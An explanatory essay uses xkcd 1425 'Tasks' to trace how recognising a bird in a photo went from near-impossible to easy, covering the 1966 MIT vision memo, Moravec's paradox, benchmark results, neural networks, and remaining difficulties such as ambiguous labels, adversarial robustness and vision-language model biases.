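# xkcd 1425 "Tasks": the bird-photo problem as a measure of AI progress

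## What does the comic say, and why was recognising a bird thought so hard?

xkcd's *Tasks* (2014) is a one-panel comic by the American cartoonist Randall Munroe, who published it on 24 September 2014 as number 1425 of the webcomic xkcd. A woman sits at a computer and a colleague stands behind her, describing an app. When a user takes a photo, the colleague says, the app should check whether the user is in a national park. The programmer calls that an "easy GIS lookup" and asks for a few hours. (A GIS, or geographic information system, is a database of maps.) The app should also check, the colleague goes on, whether the photo is of a bird. "I'll need a research team and five years," she answers. In the caption Munroe remarks that computer scientists can struggle to make other people see what separates "the easy and the virtually impossible".

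The joke works because the park task and the bird task sound alike. Both require a yes-or-no answer about a photo, and the person requesting them together cannot tell from the wording that one would take an afternoon and the other would need a research programme. The bird task has since become easy, but the programmer Simon Willison (2024), marking the comic's tenth anniversary, thought its key idea still held.

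Munroe's comics also carry hidden text that appears when the reader rests the cursor on the picture. In this one, Munroe writes that in the 1960s Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had a couple of undergraduates spend a summer programming a computer to identify objects through a camera, and expected them to finish by the end of it. Munroe adds that half a century later "we're still working on it."

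### Why the park task is easy

The park task is easy because a phone can save its latitude and longitude with the picture. It works out this position from satellite signals, or from nearby cell towers and Wi-Fi hotspots. The GIS stores the boundary of each park as a polygon, a closed chain of points with known latitudes and longitudes. The program only has to check whether the photo's coordinates lie inside a park's polygon.

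A program can check this by drawing a straight line from the photo's position, in any direction, to a point well clear of the park and counting how often the line crosses the boundary. Each crossing takes the line from inside to outside or back in, and the far end is outside. So the photographer was in the park if the count is odd and outside it if the count is even, however ragged the boundary. A park with ten thousand boundary points needs about ten thousand small comparisons, which a phone can do in well under a second. The programmer would spend most of the few hours fetching the boundaries and connecting the parts.

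People are worse than phones at telling whether a photo was taken in a park. Readers who annotate the comic on a fan wiki, in explain xkcd's *1425*, point out that people generally find this question harder than the bird question. A photo of some pine trees gives few clues about which side of a park boundary they stand on. The same readers have argued over the word "easy". One objected in 2020 that the lookup depends on a satellite system that cost $12 billion to set up. Another answered that the programmer is building an app and can take the satellites as given. The second reader seems right, because "easy" in the comic means that other people have already solved the hard part and a programmer can use their solution.

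The park task is also easy only when the photo file includes coordinates. Without them, the program has only the picture, so the task becomes a vision problem too, and probably a harder one than recognising the bird.

### Why nobody could write rules for the bird task

The bird task is image classification, which means assigning a label such as "bird" to a whole image without locating the object. The program receives the photo as a grid of numbers. A 12-megapixel photo has 12 million dots, each with three numbers, usually from 0 to 255, for its red, green and blue light. The program therefore receives 36 million numbers, none of which on its own represents a feather or a beak. Before a programmer can use the rule "if it has a beak, it is a bird", they must specify which arrangements of numbers are beaks.

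Photos of the same sparrow on the same branch can produce very different numbers. When a cloud passes, nearly all the numbers fall. If the photographer turns the camera slightly, the same values move to other places in the grid. From ten times as far away, the bird covers a hundredth as many dots. Its beak may shrink to a speck when it faces the lens or be hidden under a wing when it sleeps, and a leaf may hide half of the bird. The rule also has to accept penguins, ostriches and a heron in flight, but reject aeroplanes, which explain xkcd gives as a likely false alarm. Two photos of birds may have almost no numbers in common at the same places in the grid, while a distant bird and a distant plane may differ in only a few.

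A photo also holds less information than the scene did, because it is flat and still. Someone standing under the tree has two eyes to help judge depth and can watch the animal move against the leaves.

The programmer also couldn't get the rules by asking a person. Almost anyone can recognise a bird, but they would explain how by listing parts such as wings, a beak and feathers, and the programmer would then need rules for recognising each part.

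### What MIT planned in the summer of 1966

Written rules can work if the objects are plain enough, and the people in Munroe's hover text started with such objects. Their plan survives in *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), a short memo dated 7 July 1966 that MIT's online archive lists as number 100 in the AI laboratory's series. Seymour Papert was a mathematician who worked alongside Minsky in MIT's AI group.

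Papert wanted programs that would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe the shape and surface of each region, and finally name the objects by matching them against a vocabulary of known ones. The objects for July were balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, with faces of uniform colour or texture, in front of an even background. In August the group was to move on to busier surfaces and backgrounds (Papert's examples are a cigarette pack with writing on it and a battery) and then to things like tools and cups, but the list included no animals.

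In this design, the programs were to list each region's properties, such as its size, its surface and the points on its boundary. A rule would compare a pattern with that list and, where the two matched, could change the list. Papert's example is a cylinder. One face has a smooth convex outline, and the other has an outline in four pieces: a straight line, a smooth convex curve, another straight line and a smooth concave curve, with opposite pieces parallel. This is a fair description of nearly every tin can seen from slightly above, but no similar description fits sparrows, let alone all birds.

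Munroe repeats the popular version of the story, which is inaccurate in several places. Papert wrote the plan, and Minsky's name does not appear in it. Papert assigned parts of the system to eleven named people, rather than a couple of students, with Gerald Sussman, an undergraduate, as coordinator. One of the eleven, Leslie Lamport, later a prominent computer scientist, recalls in *Summer Vision Programs* that he programmed in Lisp for the project. On the day the comic came out, a reader of explain xkcd asked whether any evidence from the time showed that Minsky had assigned the work.

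In *50 years of computer vision* (2016), computer vision researcher Matthew Turk reports hearing Minsky say in class that the group had not been so naive. By Minsky's account, the memo covered one early project, not object recognition in general, and Sussman got the job because the group wanted a fresh perspective and a bit of a shake-up. Turk points out that Papert described the aim as "a significant part of a visual system", not the whole of one. Turk also dates the birth of computer vision to Larry Roberts's 1963 MIT thesis on how machines could perceive solid objects.

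This is a secondhand account of a man's memory, and he was defending his own group, but the July list of balls and bricks supports it. The group was still optimistic, since Papert made naming objects the final goal and hoped to get from plain bricks to cups in about eight weeks. MIT Technology Review's *The tricky challenge of making machines that see* (1968) describes what the group could do two years later. Its computer, with a television camera and a mechanical arm, could recognise blocks of various sizes and shapes and stack them into a tower. The arm was an addition, but the objects were still close to the ones Papert had set for July 1966. Minsky and Papert's *1968–1969 Progress Report* (1969) again describes the group's work on computer vision in detail.

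### Moravec's paradox

Experiences like these led the roboticist Hans Moravec to observe in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, while it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended not to leave descendants, so the parts of the brain that do this work are very good at it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and held that it is not especially difficult in itself, but that people find it difficult because humans are new to it. Seeing feels effortless because the brain does it very well and mostly unconsciously,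 and people don't admire the ability because everybody has it.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) roughly estimated how far computers' perception lagged behind their reasoning. When researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their reasoning programs in the early 1970s, the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991 two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon University played chess at grandmaster level, but someone had to type in the moves because a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable. Moravec compared the circuits of the retina with programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that matching one retina would take a billion computations a second, about what a leading supercomputer could then do. He extrapolated that matching a whole brain would take ten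 thousand times as much. By these estimates, an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense. These figures are guesses, and the ranking of the tasks matters more than the exact values.

Munroe does not mention Moravec in the comic, but readers made the connection, and explain xkcd now presents the comic as a modern illustration of Moravec's paradox. The comparison partly fits, because spotting a bird in a picture is something that a small child can do and computers could not. But Moravec contrasted perception with adult reasoning, and a GIS lookup is hardly reasoning. It belongs with arithmetic, at the far end of Moravec's scale. The comic therefore shows a wider gap than the one in *Mind Children*, but a less surprising one, because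 few people would be puzzled that a computer is good at comparing coordinates.

The comic does fit the looser version of Moravec's paradox that many people have in mind today, that whatever is hard for humans is easy for computers, and the other way round. Moravec's own claim was about reasoning and perception. This distinction comes from an online essay, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, whose title refers to the habit of judging by the examples that come to mind most easily.

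The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan challenges that general rule in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. He argues that nobody has ever tested the rule and that the evidence for it comes from a selected set of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring how bright an image is, and programmers deal with them every day without remark. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or picking hit songs, and serious researchers mostly leave them alone. People talk about the remaining tasks, which are easy for one and hard for the other. Anyone who looks only at those will see a strong opposition between what is easy for people and what is easy for machines, whether or not it exists across all tasks.

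This objection to the general rule is hard to answer. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Jacob Schaal (2025) did at least avoid picking tasks by hand. Schaal had three language models score more than 19,000 task descriptions from a US government database covering the whole labour market. They used four criteria, one of which stood for Moravec's paradox. Management and scientific work came out as most open to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as least, much as the paradox would suggest. But the models were judging by criteria that Schaal drew from a theory of the paradox, so the scores show what follows if the theory is right and are a weak test of whether it is.

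A better reply is to give up the general rule and defend the narrower claim in Ege Erdil's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), that difficulty for humans is at best weakly correlated with difficulty for AI. Tic-tac-toe does not refute that claim. Erdil also revises the evolutionary explanation, arguing that a skill is hard to copy when it is old and when improving it kept helping our ancestors survive and reproduce. Age alone is not enough, because basic communication is old and computers exchange information far faster than people do. Vision meets both conditions. Erdil calls this explanation speculative, but it comes with an attractive account of why the paradox feels odd, which is that people judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers exceed the typical one. Chess grandmasters are far better than typical players, while hardly anyone is much better than the next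 person at noticing a bird in a photo, so noticing the bird seems easy. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) supports the same view, arguing that playing chess far better than people do is not computationally hard and that humans are simply bad at it.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story, because abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could have without the older abilities underneath it. The early reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked only in closed domains, where someone had specified all the rules in advance. This distinction between closed and open problems arguably suits the comic better than Moravec's own, because checking coordinates against polygons is a closed problem, while a photo can have anything in it.

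The paradox has been a poor forecast. The robotics company Physical Intelligence defended it in a December 2025 post, observing that language models could solve olympiad mathematics problems at gold-medal level but could not write down the answer with a pencil. Yet the company's own success at household chores had prompted the post. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson had set 15 everyday challenges for humanoid robots, expecting them to take years. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Computer vision was also a standard illustration of the paradox, Narayanan notes in *AI as Normal Technology*, until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012 and 2013, before Munroe published the comic.

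## How did checking a photo for a bird become easy?

When Munroe drew the comic, researchers had been measuring progress on the bird task for seven years. PASCAL VOC, a yearly computer vision contest that ran from 2005 to 2012, posed the comic's question almost word for word. Its organisers, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, give the question as "does the image contain any instances of a particular object class?" in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, their review of the contest's later years. From 2007, "bird" was one of the contest's 20 classes.

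The photos came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they showed ordinary scenes, and the bird might be small or half hidden. Each team trained its program on labelled photos. The organisers then handed out test photos without labels (about 11,000 in 2012), and the program had to give each one a score for how likely it was to contain a bird.

### How the contest scored a program

The organisers sorted the test photos by confidence, highest first, and calculated the average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100% for how well a program ranks the photos with birds above the rest. Suppose three photos contain birds and the program ranks them 1st, 2nd and 4th. The precision at each bird is the share of photos up to that point that contain one, which is 1/1 at the first bird, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The AP is the mean of these, (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or about 92%.

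Counting right answers would have been simpler but misleading, because only 765 of the 11,540 photos that teams could train and tune on in 2012 contained a bird. A program that always answered "no bird" would have been right about 93% of them. Ranking the photos at random, by contrast, gives an AP of only about 7%.

AP measures how well a program ranks the photos, so an AP of 80% does not mean that it gets four photos in five right. Whoever builds the app must still decide how confident the program has to be before it answers yes. In 2010 the organisers also changed the formula, from sampling the precision at eleven fixed points to using every point. The ranking above scores 92% under the new formula and would score 91% under the old one. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same test photos and the same formula.

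### The best that hand-designed features could do

In the final contest, in 2012, bird scores ranged from 31.0% to 80.8%. A team from the National University of Singapore and two partner institutions scored highest. Birds ranked twelfth of the 20 classes by best score. Aeroplanes, which a bird detector would be likely to mistake for birds, were the easiest class, with a best score of 97.3%.

The winning team's program learned to recognize birds from example photos, without a hand-written rule for beaks. It built on a standard method called a bag of visual words, which starts by describing small patches of each photo with a formula that people designed, based for example on which way the edges in a patch run. The method groups similar-looking patches from all the training photos, and each group becomes a "visual word". It then represents each photo as a list of how often each word occurs in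 it. A support vector machine, a program that learns the boundary between two sets of examples, uses these counts to separate bird photos from all others. The Singapore team refined this method by splitting classes into subcategories, such as different types of chair, and by using the results of a second program that searched the photo for the object window by window.

The last step of this method already used machine learning, but people still decided what to measure in a patch, which was the first step. By 2012 researchers had been refining such designs for years, and combining them could still improve results. Everingham and colleagues later merged the outputs of all the 2012 entries into one classifier, which scored almost five points higher on birds than the winner had.

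Locating a bird was much harder than telling that a photo contained one. In a separate part of the contest, programs had to draw a box around each bird. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the total area the two covered. The best bird score was 25.0%. One of the leading programs, from Oxford, found essentially none of the smallest tenth of the birds. Everingham and colleagues noticed an even wider gap for boats and suggested, plausibly, that this was because water suggests a boat without showing where it is. Sky and branches may have helped programs recognize bird photos in the same way.

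### The network that had seen a million photos

The method that overtook these programs became known through another contest, which used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. Entrants had five guesses at which of 1,000 labels was right for each photo. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional neural network, a trained program that detects small patterns across an image and combines them, layer by layer, into larger ones. Its five guesses were all wrong for 16.4% of the photos, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up.

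*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) traces convolutional networks back to work published in 1989, which led to programs that read handwritten digits. It attributes their sudden later success to much larger sets of labelled photos, graphics chips that made it practical to train big networks, and better ways of stopping a network from memorising its training photos.

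In November 2013, researchers tried a network of this kind on the VOC photos. They first trained it on 1.3 million ImageNet photos, which took about 12 days on a single graphics card. Then they replaced its last layer with a new one for the 20 VOC classes and trained only that layer on the contest's photos. On the 2012 test photos, the network scored 88.4% for birds, compared with 80.8% for the contest winner.

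The network's mean over all 20 classes was 79.0%, below the winner's 82.2%. It beat the winner on only five classes: birds, boats, cats, dogs and sheep, with the largest gain on birds. Zeiler and Fergus point out that their network could give each photo only one label, while a VOC photo may show a person, a sofa and a dog together. ImageNet probably helped with the animals, since its 1,000 labels include dozens of kinds of bird and over a hundred breeds of dog.

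The comparison is also uneven because the Singapore team had used only the contest's own photos. Zeiler and Fergus reply that researchers had designed the older features with the help of outside pictures too. This is true but rather weak, since adjusting a few settings on photos of pedestrians is very different from learning from 1.3 million labelled photos. The outside photos also made a large difference in their own results. On Caltech-101, another test of object recognition, with 30 training photos per class, the pretrained network got 86.5% right, and the same design trained from scratch got 46.5%. So the 2013 result does not prove that networks make better use of the same data. This hardly matters for the programmer in the comic, who could use any photos she liked.

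Two more results came out before the comic, both on the 2007 test photos. In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) used OverFeat, a network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet and made public, without training it further. They ran each VOC photo through it and recorded the 4,096 numbers produced by one of its last layers. They then trained a simple support vector machine to tell birds from everything else using those numbers. In a second version, they added cropped and rotated copies of the training photos. *CNN* (June 2014), whose title is the usual abbreviation for these networks, describes a more thorough adaptation called fine-tuning, which continues training a pretrained model on VOC photos. All the layers change, the early ones least.

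| System, tested on the VOC 2007 photos | Bird score (AP) |
|---|---|
| Best entry in the 2007 contest | 56.1% |
| Best earlier method in the comparison by Razavian and colleagues | 64.8% |
| Ready-made network and simple classifier (March 2014) | 83.5% |
| The same, with cropped and rotated copies | 86.5% |
| Fine-tuned network in *CNN* (June 2014) | 87.5% |

Most of the improvement came with the switch to a pretrained model, and the simplest way of using one worked nearly as well as the most thorough. So in September 2014, a programmer who knew this research could have downloaded a network and built a respectable bird classifier without her own research team.

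Researchers still use the 2007 photos, though there is little room left for higher scores. *Multi-label Classification with Panoptic Context Aggregation Networks* (2025) reports a mean AP of 96.4% across all 20 classes, not just birds. The previous best was 96.1%.

### How the network recognises a bird

Flickr answered the comic on 20 October 2014, less than four weeks after it appeared, with a website called Park or Bird that did both tasks. For the park task, the site used the coordinates stored with the photo, as the programmer had proposed. For the bird task, it used a convolutional neural network. The programmer had asked for a research team and five years. Flickr already had the technology, according to *Introducing*, the blog post that launched the site, because its vision team had spent the past year or so teaching a network to recognise more than 1,000 things.

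The network receives the same grid of numbers that people had failed to write rules for. Its first layer uses filters to look for very simple patterns. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, which has a similar design, each filter is a grid of 7 by 7 dots, with one number for each colour at each dot. The network lays the filter over a patch of the photo, multiplies each number in the filter by the number beneath it in the photo, and adds up the results. The sum is high where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as a diagonal edge. The network then moves the filter two dots along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the photo. The result is a map of where that pattern occurs, and the first layer makes 96 of these maps, one for each filter.

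Next the network sets all negative values in the maps to zero and keeps only the highest value in each small neighbourhood, so that the exact position of an edge matters less. The second layer applies its filters to these maps instead of the photo, which lets it respond to combinations of edges, such as corners and circles. In Flickr's description, later layers might recognise eyes and beaks, and the layers after those might recognise heads and wings.

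The network learns its filters from labelled photos, so the programmer never has to specify which arrangements of numbers are beaks, the step that made written rules hopeless. The numbers in the filters start out meaningless. For each training photo, the network calculates how probable each label is, and the training program compares this with the correct label. The program then calculates whether raising or lowering each number in the filters slightly would have brought the answer closer, and adjusts the number a little in that direction. Zeiler and Fergus went through their 1.3 million photos 70 times in this way.

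To see what the filters had learned, Zeiler and Fergus traced strong responses in each layer back to the parts of the photo that had caused them. The second layer responded to corners and edges, and the third to textures such as mesh. In the fourth, one filter responded to dogs' faces and another to birds' legs. The fifth responded to whole objects in various poses, although one of its filters responded to the grass in the background.

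They also found that a small shift or enlargement of a photo changed the first layer's output a great deal but the top layer's much less, and the final answer stayed stable. Rotating the photo usually did affect the answer. In another test, they slid a grey square across photos to hide one part at a time. The probability of the right label fell sharply when the square covered the object, so the network was not judging by the surroundings alone. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but not its ball, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball".

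The top of Flickr's network turns the whole photo into a short list of numbers that summarises what the layers have found. Flickr passed this list to more than 1,000 small classifiers, including one for birds. Each classifier gives a yes or no for one kind of object or scene. A photo can therefore get a yes for both "bird" and "tree", which avoids the difficulty that Zeiler and Fergus had with the VOC photos. Flickr said it was "pretty good" at recognising birds but published no score with the launch.

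### Thirty seconds on a laptop

Flickr had trained its network on millions of images, but by 2022 a beginner could build a bird classifier with a few hundred. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, opened that year's edition of the online course *Practical Deep Learning for Coders* by showing the comic and building the classifier on the laptop he was presenting from.

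The code is in a short public notebook, fastai's *Is it a bird?*. The program searches the web for photos of birds and of forests, adding "sun" and "shade" to some searches to vary the lighting, and saves about 200 of each in separate folders. It deletes any broken files and shrinks the rest. The folder names serve as labels, so nobody has to label the photos by hand. The program sets aside a random fifth of the photos to check the result. It then downloads resnet18, a small network already trained on ImageNet, and fine-tunes it on the remaining photos in three rounds.

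Training took under 30 seconds. Howard reports that the model usually gets all the set-aside photos right. In the demonstration, it also gave a probability of 1.0000 that one photo showed a bird. This is weak evidence, because the photo came from almost the same web search as the training photos and may have been among them.

Most of the work was done before those 30 seconds. Other people had collected and labelled more than a million photos and trained resnet18 on them, and the lesson only adjusts the trained model. The bird task had become easy in the same sense as the park task, where the programmer relies on satellites and maps she did not have to make.

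The lesson also solves a narrower problem than the one in the comic. Howard needed examples of photos without birds, and since a search for "not a bird" doesn't work, he chose forests. The finished model can label a photo only as "bird" or "forest", and the lesson doesn't test which label it would give an aeroplane. It might well be "bird", because a plane against the sky looks more like the typical bird photo than like a forest. A bird among trees is another uncertain case, and an app for visitors to national parks would receive many such photos. A perfect score on the set-aside photos doesn't show how the model would handle either case, because those photos came from the same searches.

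One of Howard's students ran into this problem within days. In *How my pet cat taught me a lesson about validation data*, Strick van Linschoten (2022) reused the notebook's code to tell photos of one ginger cat, Mr Blupus, from photos of other ginger cats. The model got 96.5% of the set-aside photos right. But Mr Blupus lived indoors, and the same sheets and carpets appeared in many of his photos, so the model might have learned to recognise the house. Strick van Linschoten then retrained the model without any photos from certain places. It scored 98% on photos set aside in the usual way and 93.2% on 118 photos from the excluded places. The model had evidently learned something about the cat, but the usual check had overstated its accuracy. All 118 photos showed Mr Blupus, so the second test could not measure how often the model mistook another cat for him.

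### A classifier that needs no bird photos

Howard's method still requires the builder to collect photos and train a model. Willison's *Is it a bird?* (2025), a web page with the same name as Howard's notebook, requires neither step. The user drops in a picture or points a camera at something, and the page checks whether the image contains a bird. The model runs in the browser, so the photo never leaves the user's device.

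The page uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on hundreds of millions of pictures from the internet and their accompanying text, so that a picture's list would be similar to the list for its own text and different from the lists for other pictures' text.

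Anyone can turn CLIP into a classifier by writing down the possible answers, such as "a photo of a bird" and "a photo of a landscape". CLIP converts the photo and each phrase into a list of numbers, then measures how similar the photo's list is to each phrase's. The usual measure treats the lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the photo scores 0.29 with the bird phrase and 0.21 with the landscape phrase, the answer is "bird".

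Nobody has to train a new model, because CLIP has already learned from captions what people call a bird. The gap in Howard's lesson also becomes easy to fix. A builder can type "a photo of an aeroplane" as a third answer, but still has to think of aeroplanes and test the classifier on photos of them.

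## What is still hard about recognising a bird?

Recognising a bird is now easy in an ordinary photo with the bird in plain view. By 2018, a standard network trained on ImageNet could tell clear photos of birds from clear photos of bicycles without a mistake if it could skip the fifth of the photos on which its confidence was lowest. The task is harder when the photo is unusual or the user wants to know more than whether a bird is there.

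### Does a painted bird count?

The colleague in the comic never says whether a toy, a painting or a statue counts as a bird, and people disagree about unusual pictures more than one might expect. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023) studied the results of a contest from early 2021. Ten entrants searched Open Images, a collection of about nine million photos with machine-made labels, for photos whose labels might be wrong. Of the 23 labels in the contest, "bird" received the most entries, 2,781.

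Professional raters in the United States, India and Canada then judged the photos. In the first round, 19 raters looked at each photo and chose "Bird", "Not Bird" or "Unable to tell". In the second round, 14 raters looked at each photo on which people had disagreed with each other or with an image classifier. They saw a machine's answer and said whether it was right. Parrish and colleagues called a photo clear if at least 66% of its raters gave the same yes-or-no answer. By that standard, 1,305 photos showed a bird, 43 did not, and 1,433, just over half, were ambiguous.

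The entrants had deliberately looked for difficult photos, so this share doesn't apply to ordinary holiday pictures. But the causes of disagreement could affect any set of labels. One cause was where the raters lived. For one photo, 92% of the American raters said "bird", while 86% of the Indian raters were unsure. Another cause was the wording of the question. For one picture, 32% of raters said "bird" in the first round and 93% did in the second, when they knew that a machine had said it was not a bird. Across all 23 labels, more than a third of the photos rated in both rounds changed category, although only 15 photos changed from a clear yes to a clear no or the reverse.

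Parrish and colleagues recommend that developers recruit labellers from the communities the system will affect, stop expecting one correct label for every photo, and measure disagreement and compare it between groups of labellers. This is good advice for a company that labels millions of photos, but it doesn't settle what an app should do with a statue, because that depends on what the app is for. A birdwatcher's log should reject the statue, and a search tool for holiday photos should probably find it. Even with better computer vision, the programmer in the comic would have to ask her colleague which one he wanted.

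### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Researchers can avoid these disputes by using only photos that everyone agrees on. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) did this in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, which proposed a contest to build a classifier that never makes a confident mistake. Each photo showed either a bird or a bicycle, and at least three people had to be certain which. The bird also had to be whole, unobscured and large enough to fill half the picture. The contest excluded toys, paintings and sculptures.

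A program could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. To stop programs from abstaining every time, the organisers required 80% accuracy on a private set of ordinary photos. Entrants also had to publish their code and trained model. Attackers could then study the program and submit any picture they liked, including one altered to mislead it. If the judges all saw a bicycle and the program answered "bird", or the other way round, the program was beaten. The first program to go unbeaten for 90 days would win half the prize money.

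This is much stricter than requiring high accuracy. A program that is right about 99.9% of photos still loses as soon as an attacker finds one it gets wrong.

The organisers began with a warm-up that used fixed attacks. Two made small changes to the photo's pixels, chosen to mislead the program, and a third rotated and shifted the photo. According to the scoreboard on the project's code page, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, the ImageNet network that had made no mistakes on clean photos got 92.2% right after rotations and shifts, but only 1.6% and 4.0% after the two pixel attacks. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato entered a program that scored 100% against every attack.

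The organisers announced that they were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest, which seems never to have opened. The project's code last changed in September 2020, according to the *unrestricted-adversarial-examples* entry in Good First Issue, a directory of open-source software.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because entrants knew the attacks in advance. Brown and colleagues had shown that adding random noise to each photo and rounding the program's confidence to 0 or 1 could stop both pixel attacks. This hides the information the attacks rely on without making the program better at recognising birds. So the warm-up left open whether any bird classifier could withstand people who were free to try anything. That hardly matters for the app in the comic, since visitors to a national park have little reason to fool it. It matters more for Brown and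 colleagues' example of a self-driving car whose program reports with high confidence that nobody is in front of it.

### Is the model looking at the bird?

A classifier can also get the right answer by relying on the background, such as the sky or water that often surrounds a bird. A common test for this is Waterbirds, a set of images in which researchers pasted birds onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training images, nearly all the waterbirds have water behind them and nearly all the landbirds have land. A network that has learned the backgrounds will do well on a duck on a lake but badly on a duck in a forest. Researchers therefore report accuracy on the rare pairings separately, because average accuracy can be high even when accuracy on those pairings is low.

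The second round of the Open Images study offers some evidence that backgrounds mislead classifiers on real photos too. Six Google image classifiers all got the same 710 photos wrong. For 212 of these, at least a quarter of the raters blamed the background, and for 389, at least a quarter blamed a resemblance in shape. Raters could give two reasons. The figures cover all 23 labels, though, and the raters could only guess why the classifiers had failed.

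Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, have another shortcut, which is to rely on what they learned about birds in training. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects their answers about pictures. The researchers used an image generator to draw well-known animals and add a leg to each, then discarded the unconvincing results. This left 91 animals, including 23 three-legged birds. They asked five leading models of the time, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, how many legs each animal had. The models had made no mistakes on a sample of unaltered pictures, but about 1% of their answers on the three-legged birds were right.

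The same thing happened with other familiar subjects, such as shoe logos with an extra stripe and chessboards with a missing piece. Across all seven kinds of picture, the models averaged 17% accuracy, and about three quarters of their answers matched the wrong answer that Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge or the rest of the picture. Adding the subject's name to the image made accuracy slightly worse. Removing the background nearly doubled it, a gain of 21 points, perhaps because the models then had fewer clues about what the subject was supposed to be.

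A three-legged chicken is still a bird, so none of this counts against the models on the bird task. If anything, they recognise the bird too readily and then answer from memory.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *CounterCount* (2026), 16 models counted correctly in 91.6% of normal images and 49.5% of altered ones, while people scored almost perfectly. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a wider gap for OpenAI's GPT-5, with 93.2% on normal counting images and 15.1% on altered ones. The two tests use different images, so the scores don't show which models count better. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 may do much better.

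Models seem to register the extra leg. *CounterCount* concludes that they take in the visual evidence but give it too little weight, and that they rely on it more when a user warns them that the count may be unusual or lets them reason first. Training also helped in *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), where researchers trained two small models to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. The models' accuracy on Vo and colleagues' altered animals rose from zero to between 22% and 35%, depending on the model and the training method. They improved less, and less consistently, on the other altered subjects.

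### Which bird, and how many?

Someone who photographs a bird in a national park probably knows it is a bird and wants to know what kind. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) built Bio-VQA, a test with 1.86 million questions of this sort about 217,000 images of living things, and gave it to 18 vision-language models that anyone can download.

The models did worse the more exact the name had to be. On average they got the phylum right for 72.5% of images, the family for 38.2% and the scientific name for 12.3%. The best model reached 26.9% on scientific names, against 54.4% for BioCLIP-2, a specialist program for identifying species. BioCLIP-2 had been trained on the collection the images came from, and it could choose from a fixed list of names. Birds form a class, the rank below phylum, and the models' average at that rank was 54.5%. The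 images also include spiders and mosses, and the models had to produce the class name unprompted, so this figure doesn't mean they miss half of all birds.

Producing the name is a large part of the difficulty. The models were right 3.9% of the time when they had to supply an organism's common name themselves, and 64.5% of the time when they chose from four names for the same images.

One part of Bio-VQA contains 11,788 photos, all of birds. The models could often describe a bird's features, such as the colour of its wing, but they were worse at naming the body part under a marker. Even when a model named the part correctly, it could rarely identify whether the part was the left or right one. 17 of the 18 models scored at or below chance on that question.

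The models also counted animals poorly. Qwen3-VL-32B, one of the best models, counted groups of two to ten everyday objects exactly 94.9% of the time, but groups of two to ten animals only 41.7% of the time. The animals were bees, beetles and other wildlife, so the figure for flocks of birds might differ.

All 18 models are fairly small, and each had one attempt per question, without step-by-step reasoning. Rayeed and colleagues point out that they did not test commercial models such as GPT-5 and have no human scores for comparison. Their results are therefore better evidence of which questions are hard than of how well the best AI can answer them.

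A program built for a few species can do much better. Nishikawa (2026), in *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification*, wanted wind farms to recognise approaching birds of prey in time to stop a turbine. At one kilometre, such a bird may be only a few tens of pixels wide. Nishikawa's best choice for high accuracy was a network that told six Japanese species apart 96% of the time from images of 144 by 144 pixels. From images of 16 by 16 pixels, another network was right 72% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. These scores may be somewhat too high. About 1,000 of the images were video frames, and Nishikawa divided the collection image by image, so nearly identical frames could have ended up in both the training set and the test set.

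### Whether there was a bird at all

The bird-or-bicycle rules accepted a photorealistic rendering as a bird. That was harmless in 2018, but anyone can now make such a picture by typing a sentence. *Can AI Ruin Something as Innocent as Birdwatching?* (Hawking, July 2026) describes a letter in a Nature journal from scientists at Cornell and Manchester Metropolitan University. They warned that AI-generated and AI-enhanced images are turning up in databases such as iNaturalist, where amateurs record the wildlife they have seen. Researchers use these records to work out where species live and how they behave.

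Hawking adds that the damage could compound, because apps that identify birds learn from records like these. False records could make the apps worse, and worse apps would lead honest birdwatchers to file more false records. It is unclear how serious this is, because moderators have caught several examples but the scientists say they don't know how many others have gone unnoticed.

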